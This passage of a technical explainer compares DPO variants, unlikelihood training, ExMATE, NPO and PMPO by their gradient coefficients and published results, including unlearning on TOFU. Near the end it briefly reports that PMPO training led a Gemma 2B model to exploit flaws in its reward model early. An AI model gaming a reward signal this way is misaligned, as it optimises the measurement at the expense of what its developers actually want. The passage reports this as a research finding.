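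Cho and colleagues compared four of the methods directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models on UltraFeedback for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and on UltraInteract for GSM8K:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO+NLL | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO scored highest each time, 1.5 to 2.5 points above DPO. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the share a model answers correctly has a standard error of nearly 2 points. Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once and reported each method's score at its best learning rate and number of epochs. The consistent ranking favours bounded DPO, but each individual difference could be due to chance.

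*Gradient-Gated DPO* has the clearest effect on likelihoods. On Pythia-410M and Anthropic's dialogues, the log-likelihood of chosen responses rose by 1.2 to 1.3 nats with gating but fell by 11.9 under DPO. Unrelated responses lost 1.4 to 3.9 nats with gating, compared with 27.6 under DPO. The margin was also smaller with gating, at 8.5 to 8.9 nats instead of 14.45, so some of the improvement could come from less extensive training. IPO is a fairer comparison because it reached a margin similar to gating's. Its chosen responses lost about 1 nat, which is about 2 nats worse than with gating.

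Gating can also overshoot and make the rejected responses more likely than they were before training. On LLaMA-7B, DPO lowered their log-probability by only 0.88 nats, and the percentile gate left it 0.08 nats above its starting value. This is consistent with the one-step formula, in which a small g can push d_w/d_l above the band, where both responses become more likely.

### Does a likelier chosen response mean better outputs?

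The methods mostly change likelihoods as the two-term formula predicts, but this doesn't always improve outputs. Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO+NLL drove the probability of chosen responses towards 1 and that of rejected ones towards 0, but when asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the resulting model produced a long string of meaningless fractions. DPOP also made the chosen responses more likely, but its model answered 0.8. DPO made them less likely, and its model repeated one equation over and over. Only the bounded DPO model gave the correct answers, 3 and −3, though it wrote a wrong equation along the way.

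That example is a single question after extreme overfitting, but weaker versions of the mismatch appear in ordinary training. DPO+NLL scored slightly below DPO on GSM8K, despite having a much stronger term for raising chosen responses. On LLaMA-7B and UltraFeedback, plain DPO already raised the log-probability of chosen responses by 1.13 nats, so gating had no drop to correct. Judge models still preferred the gated versions' answers, as they did in all 32 comparisons in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where win rates ranged from 52.0% to 68.7%. Either gating helps for some reason other than keeping the chosen response's probability from falling, or the preference is partly noise. Each comparison used only 30 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

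The AlpacaFarm experiment by Tajwar and colleagues is a stronger counterexample. In that experiment, DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, yet its outputs got higher reward-model scores than those of supervised training, whose only objective is to raise that likelihood.

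## How do preference losses differ from supervised losses on negative examples?

Supervised training can use bad examples as well as good ones. Researchers were training language models on examples of what not to write years before DPO, and newer supervised losses make a model forget text it has already learned. Each of these losses has a push-down term. For a negative example with probability P, the term has the form

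−η · k · ∇_θ log P

The losses differ in the coefficient k. For a loss on whole responses, k is the incentive coefficient d_l. A loss on single tokens has a separate k for each token.

### Deriving the coefficients

Gradient ascent flips the sign of the supervised fine-tuning loss, so it minimises log π(y_l|x). The derivative of this loss with respect to the log-likelihood is 1, so k stays at 1 however unlikely the response becomes.

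The unlikelihood loss comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, who wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. When their standard model always picked the likeliest next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. At each position, their loss penalises a set of unwanted tokens, by default those that have already occurred in the text, leaving out the correct next token. For an unwanted token with probability p, the loss is −log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is 1/(1 − p), and p changes by p for each unit change in log p, so

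k = p/(1 − p)

This is 9 at p = 0.9, 1 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.01. The coefficient has no upper limit, but the training step does. The score vector's own entry for the token is 1 − p, and multiplying it by k leaves p:

| Probability of the unwanted token | k, gradient ascent | Push on its logit | k, unlikelihood | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.10 | 9 | −0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |
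| 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens the model would hardly ever write, and unlikelihood training pushes hardest on the ones it would.

Tuan, Albalak and colleagues (2022), in *CausalDialogue*, had a different problem, chatbots whose replies would fit almost any remark. They collected branching conversations from a role-playing game, where one opening leads to different remarks and replies, and used a reply after the wrong remark as the negative example. Their loss, ExMATE (exponential maximum average treatment effect), borrows an idea from causal inference: a remark causes a reply to the extent that replacing the remark changes the reply's probability. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, write the loss as

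L = −(1/n_w) log P(y⁺|x⁺) + α exp((1/n_l) log P(y⁻|x⁻))

where the plus and minus signs mark the good and bad example, and α is a constant that the developer sets (they call it β). The exponential is the geometric mean g of the negative reply's token probabilities. Differentiating with respect to log P(y⁻|x⁻) gives αg/n_l, so, apart from the division by length, k = αg. A 200-token reply whose tokens each have probability 0.7 gets a coefficient of 0.7α. Tuan and Wang's own gradient formula has the probability of the whole reply in place of g. For this reply that would be about 10^−31, and the push-down term would vanish, which doesn't match their loss.

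Negative preference optimization (NPO), from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, makes a model forget part of its training data. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO loss, dropped the chosen response and multiplied by 2/β:

L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−βΔ_l)

Δ_l is the change in the negative response's log-likelihood since the reference model. The derivative of −log σ(−u) with respect to u is σ(u). Since u = βΔ_l, the chain rule adds a factor of β, which cancels the β in 2/β and leaves k = 2σ(βΔ_l), the fading weight described earlier. As β approaches zero, k approaches 1 for any fixed Δ_l, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

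Multiplying the DPO loss by the same constant makes its pair weight 2σ(β(Δ_l − Δ_w)), so fixing Δ_w at zero reduces DPO to NPO. Suppose β = 0.1 and both responses have lost 20 nats of log-probability relative to the reference model. NPO's coefficient has dropped from 1 to 0.24, while DPO's is still 1 because the margin hasn't changed. If the chosen response has instead gained 20 nats and the rejected one hasn't changed, NPO's coefficient is 1 and DPO's is 0.24.

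| Loss | k | Multiplies | What makes it fade | Needs a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 | Whole response | Nothing | No |
| Unlikelihood | αp/(1 − p) | One token | Low probability of that token | No |
| ExMATE | αg | Whole response | Low average token probability | No |
| NPO | 2σ(βΔ_l) | Whole response | A fall since the reference model | Yes |
| DPO, relative to its start | 2σ(−βh) | Whole response | A growing margin | Yes |

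Because DPO uses a reference model, it needed about twice the memory and 1.5 to 3 times the training time of the other losses in Tuan and Wang's experiments.

### How quickly each push fades

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a coefficient of 1 lowers a response's log-likelihood by one nat per step. The falls in nats under gradient ascent and NPO are then:

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 |
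|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 76 |

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic classifiers with nearly unrelated examples. The parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to its logarithm under NPO. They never stop moving under either loss, but in practice NPO's extra steps soon change very little.

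Unlikelihood training also slows down as a token's probability p falls, but it does so without a reference model. Near zero its coefficient is roughly p, so p falls about as fast as one over the number of steps. Its push depends on how likely a token is now, whereas NPO's depends on how far a response's probability has fallen relative to the reference model. A token that started at a probability of 0.001 therefore gets almost no push from the unlikelihood loss and a full one from NPO. This hardly matters for unwanted repetition, since such a token seldom appears, but it could matter for unlearning, because a memorised passage may contain many individually unlikely tokens.

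Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a set of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget some of the authors, and counted the forgetting as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers from those of a model retrained without those authors. With 1% of the data to forget, gradient ascent came closest to matching the retrained model at the sixth step and then deteriorated rapidly. At 5%, only variants of NPO passed the test. At 10%, only NPO with a supervised term on the data to be retained passed and kept the model useful.

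That supervised term also improved the forgetting. Raising its weight from 0 to 2 made the model's answers about the forgotten authors more like the retrained model's, perhaps because the term preserved the form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. So although NPO's downward push fades by itself, it worked better with a term that pushes some responses up. DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen answer was less successful, because models trained this way also tended to say they didn't know things that are common knowledge.

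### What the name "unlikelihood" hides

People sometimes misleadingly describe DPO as fine-tuning plus unlikelihood training. The DPO paper added to the confusion by calling its unweighted baseline "unlikelihood", although that baseline is fine-tuning plus gradient ascent on the rejected responses' loss. The baseline's collapse therefore isn't evidence against Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood loss, which pushes a negative example down less as its probability falls.

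One difference is that DPO works on whole responses, while the loss −log(1 − p) works on single tokens. Even the "sequence-level" loss of Welleck and colleagues is a sum of −log(1 − p) over tokens. The tokens come from a continuation that the model writes, and the loss penalises those that belong to a repeated phrase. Applied to a whole response, the formula would give k = π/(1 − π), or about 10^−31 for the 200-token response above, which is too small for the model to learn from. DPO can work on whole responses because its coefficient depends on log-ratios, which stay moderate even when the probabilities are tiny.

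The two terms of DPO also share one coefficient, so d_w/d_l is always 1. In unlikelihood training, the push-up coefficient stays at 1, while the push-down coefficient falls as the unwanted token becomes less likely. With α = 1, d_w/d_l is 0.11 when the unwanted token has probability 0.9, and 99 when it has probability 0.01. The loss therefore approaches ordinary fine-tuning as the probability of unwanted tokens falls toward zero.

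This matters most after the model has learned to separate a pair. DPO's push-up term fades along with its push-down term, and the chosen response stays at whatever likelihood it has reached. Unlikelihood training and ExMATE keep raising the good example's probability toward 1. Which is better depends on the quality of the good examples. A developer wants this continued increase for a correct one-word answer, but it isn't obviously desirable for a mediocre chosen response.

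Finally, unlikelihood training doesn't need pairs. The unwanted tokens can come from the preceding text, from the model's own output or from a separate collection. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, for example, collected examples of contradictions that a chatbot should avoid.

### Tokens that differ and tokens that agree

Tuan and Wang compare DPO, unlikelihood training and ExMATE one position at a time. They assume that the model's next-token distributions are about the same in the good and bad examples at each position. For a preference pair, this holds exactly at the first token where the two responses differ, because the preceding context is the same, and less and less afterwards. They checked the first few positions on CausalDialogue and found small differences that grew with each position.

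Take a position where the two tokens differ, and the four tokens from the earlier example. With α = 1, and with g equal to the rejected token's probability as in a one-token response, the pushes on the logits are:

| Token | Probability | Fine-tuning | Unlikelihood | ExMATE | DPO, per unit of pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.53 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Chosen | 0.25 | +0.75 | +0.78 | +0.78 | +1 |
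| Rejected | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Other | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.05 | 0 |

All the losses raise the chosen token and lower the rejected one. But unlikelihood training and ExMATE differ little from fine-tuning here, because the rejected token is already unlikely. They take probability mainly from the most likely token, whereas DPO does not change that token's logit. If the rejected token were the most likely one, with probability 0.60, unlikelihood training would lower its logit by 1.20 and ExMATE by 0.84. Unlikelihood training would also raise every unrelated token slightly, as it does whenever the rejected token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α).

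In Tuan and Wang's formula, the unlikelihood gradient on the chosen token stays bounded as the rejected token approaches certainty. The relevant term, p_l p_w/(1 − p_l), can't exceed p_l because p_w can't exceed 1 − p_l. This contradicts their statement that the gradient explodes.

Where the two examples have the same token, the good example pushes it up and the bad one pushes it down. If the distributions are equal and the token has probability p, the net pushes on its logit are:

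- DPO: 0
- Unlikelihood: (1 − p) − αp
- ExMATE: (1 − p)(1 − αg)

With α = 1, unlikelihood training pushes the probability of every shared token towards one half. A word to which the model rightly gives a probability of 0.95 gets a push of −0.90. ExMATE still raises that word, by 0.015 if g is 0.7, compared with 0.05 under fine-tuning. Tuan and Wang suggest that this downward push is why unlikelihood training easily breaks a model's language, which seems right for long, similar examples. Welleck and colleagues avoid the problem because they never penalise the correct next token. It arises when someone applies their loss to whole responses that share most of their words.

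For DPO, Tuan and Wang also consider the case where the two examples have different probabilities. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of shared tokens in both contexts once the good example is more likely than the bad one. Their derivation wrongly divides the gradient for a single token by the probability of a whole response. However, a similar result does hold for single tokens, as in the earlier example where a shared word became less likely in both responses.

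### What happened in Tuan and Wang's experiments

The first experiment used CausalDialogue, where the good and bad examples contain the same reply and differ only in the remark before it. Tuan and Wang trained T5 models with 60 to 738 million parameters for five epochs. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the good replies higher probability, and "agility", the probability of the good example minus that of the bad one. ExMATE improved both measures compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Unlikelihood training improved agility but made perplexity worse. DPO ended with high perplexity and an agility of zero.

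DPO's failure is better explained by the similarity of the two contexts than by the paper's explanation, the tiny initial difference between the two probabilities. The same reply after nearly the same context has nearly the same score vector, so s_w − s_l is small. The initial probability difference was below 10^−26, but it cannot be the reason, because DPO gives every pair a starting weight of β/2 whatever the probabilities are. Two replies with log-likelihoods of −60 and −80 are 20 nats apart, yet their probabilities also differ by only about 10^−26. The comparison also favours the other two losses, which include a full supervised term, while this DPO run had no fine-tuning stage before it. Agility is a difference of probabilities, so it increases much more when a loss raises likelihoods than when it widens the margin between unlikely replies.

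The second experiment used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and Pythia-2.8B. Here DPO had by far the highest agility and a much worse perplexity, and ExMATE had the lowest perplexity with a small gain in agility. GPT-4 then compared the models' responses:

| Comparison | First wins | First loses |
|---|---|---|
| ExMATE against DPO | 47% | 40% |
| ExMATE against fine-tuning, then DPO | 32% | 36% |
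| ExMATE, then DPO, against fine-tuning, then DPO | 56% | 38% |

Tuan and Wang recommend the third recipe, which replaces the fine-tuning stage with ExMATE and keeps DPO afterwards. Human raters agreed well with GPT-4 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But Tuan and Wang don't give the number of comparisons, and with 100 comparisons, a split of 56 to 38 would be less than two standard errors from an even split. The recipe makes sense in terms of the gradient, since a fine-tuning stage normally raises rejected responses along with chosen ones, and ExMATE slightly limits the increase in rejected ones. The recipe needs to be tested on a larger model.

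### Teaching a model to answer "not"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning, unlikelihood training and DPO on a task where answers are clearly right or wrong. Current models often still answer "Madrid" when asked "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" Across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, 37% to 71% of correct answers stayed the same when the question was negated.

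They trained Gemma 3-12B-IT on about 15,000 negated questions. Fine-tuning used a random answer of the right kind, such as another city, as its target. DPO had that answer as the chosen response and the original answer as the rejected one. Unlikelihood training only pushed down the original answer. Every run also included a penalty for changing the model's answers to ordinary questions. The results on new questions from the same source, in percent, were:

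| Method | Answer changed | New answer of the right kind | Diversity of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.1 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 96.8 | 100.0 | 8.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 | 54.0 | 75.2 |
| DPO | 100.0 | 42.8 | 73.6 |

(Diversity is the share of answers other than the most frequent one in their category.)

Fine-tuning taught the model to give one stock answer per category. When the stock answer was the one to avoid, the model changed its answer in 18.8% of cases, down from 34.2% before fine-tuning. Without a term that lowers the probability of rejected answers, the loss does not mark the original answer as wrong.

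The unlikelihood result is expected, because that loss pushes one answer down and nothing up. DPO's result is more surprising, since its chosen answers were all of the right kind, yet fewer than half of the model's new answers were. The subtraction in s_w − s_l may explain this. "Paris" and "Madrid" are both cities, and the difference between them cancels most of what they share, much as the difference between "No" and "Never" cancelled their common meaning. The random targets were original answers to other questions, so the pushes towards "city" and away from it roughly balance over the whole dataset. Yoon and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also used one learning rate, 10⁻⁴, for all methods and ran DPO without a fine-tuning stage, so a lower rate or the addition of that stage might have kept more answers in the right category.

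The paper's own method avoids both failures by training towards a whole next-token distribution instead of a single answer. It enlarges the change that negation already makes to the model's logits until another token has a higher logit than the original answer. After training, the model changed 96.6% of its answers, and 99.9% of the new answers were of the right kind.

### Negative examples without a partner

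DPO can't use a rejected response that has no chosen counterpart. KTO can, with separate weights that fade for each response. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, propose a simpler rule called PMPO, which maximises

α · mean log π(accepted) − (1 − α) · mean log π(rejected) − β KL(π_ref ‖ π)

Both coefficients are constants, so the push-down term on its own is gradient ascent, and stability has to come from the KL term. The KL term adds β times the average score vector of responses drawn from the reference model to the step, which amounts to supervised fine-tuning on those responses.

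Abdolmaleki and colleagues derive this from a simple target, the reference distribution with the failures removed. One can train towards that target by imitating the successes or, equivalently, by imitating all the responses and subtracting the failures, since the successes are all the responses minus the failures. The second method produces both the push-down term and the KL term, and it works even if every labelled example is a failure.

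A small example shows the effect of the KL term. The reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A is rejected. With α = 0 and β = 2, the net coefficients on the three log-probabilities are 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The objective is largest when the probabilities equal these coefficients, which keeps B and C in their original ratio of 3 to 2. With β = 4, A's probability at the maximum is one third. With β = 1, A's coefficient is −0.5 and the three coefficients add up to zero, so the objective has no maximum and training can diverge.

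PMPO therefore specifies where the removed probability should go, which DPO's loss does not. It is redistributed in proportion to the reference model's probabilities, at least if training finds the optimum. This requires the reference model's full next-token distribution at every position, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues name the need for a good estimate of the KL term as the main limitation.

The experiments agree with the small case. In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, training on rejected actions alone worked only with β above 1, while training on accepted actions alone worked at any β they tried. In a robot-stacking task, they compared combinations of the terms with plain imitation of all the recorded attempts, good and bad:

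| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Accepted only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected | 77 |
| Imitation, accepted and rejected | 93 |

The negative examples accounted for nearly all of the difference, though Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they constructed the dataset to make the effect strong. With the language model Gemma 2B, they sampled four responses per prompt and used a reward model to accept two and reject two. Training on both accepted and rejected responses raised the reward faster than training on either alone and was competitive with DPO. However, it also led the language model to exploit flaws in the reward model soonest, and GPT-4's preference for its answers dropped partway through training.

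### Does ordinary fine-tuning also fit an implicit reward?

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that supervised and preference losses differ less than they seem to, because plain fine-tuning also learns an implicit reward. They start with the objective of matching the distribution of the demonstrations while staying close to the reference model. A standard transformation turns this into a search over reward functions, whose inner problem is the one DPO solves exactly. The reward can then be written as β log(π/π_ref) plus terms for the value of each state. If total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions) measures the mismatch, the objective reduces to maximising the log-likelihood of the demonstrations.

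The last step has a gap. The transformation replaces the measure of mismatch with its convex conjugate, and Wang, Cheng and colleagues take the conjugate of total variation to be the identity, f*(t) = t. That holds only for t between −½ and ½. Within this range, the rewards of two responses to the same prompt can differ by at most 1, so with β = 0.1 their log-ratios can differ by at most 10 nats, a limit that fine-tuning doesn't impose. The identity for every t is the conjugate of a much stricter measure, which is zero when the distributions match exactly and infinite otherwise. If the model has to match the demonstrations exactly, a penalty for leaving the reference model can't change the answer, which would explain why the penalty drops out of their final formula.

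Their weaker claim is true but uninformative, because any model is the best one for the reward β log(π/π_ref), even a model trained on random strings. Describing fine-tuning as a search for an implicit reward is useful only if it leads to predictions.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues predict from this that fine-tuning should use a smaller learning rate, because it lacks the penalty. With rates 4 and 20 times lower than usual in the fine-tuning stage, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO rose from 17.3% to 19.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 15.6% to 21.5% for Mistral-7B. The result is useful, but anyone who suspected that the usual rate was too high would have predicted the same.

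Another of their experiments shows how much the shared form leaves out. They split the data for fine-tuning and DPO into four parts and alternated between the two. The length-corrected win rates were:

| Round | After fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Each return to fine-tuning erased DPO's gains, and in the last round DPO did not recover them. Both losses change the same implicit reward, but the fine-tuning step has no −s_l term, so it can raise the rejected response more than the chosen one and undo part of the margin DPO had built.
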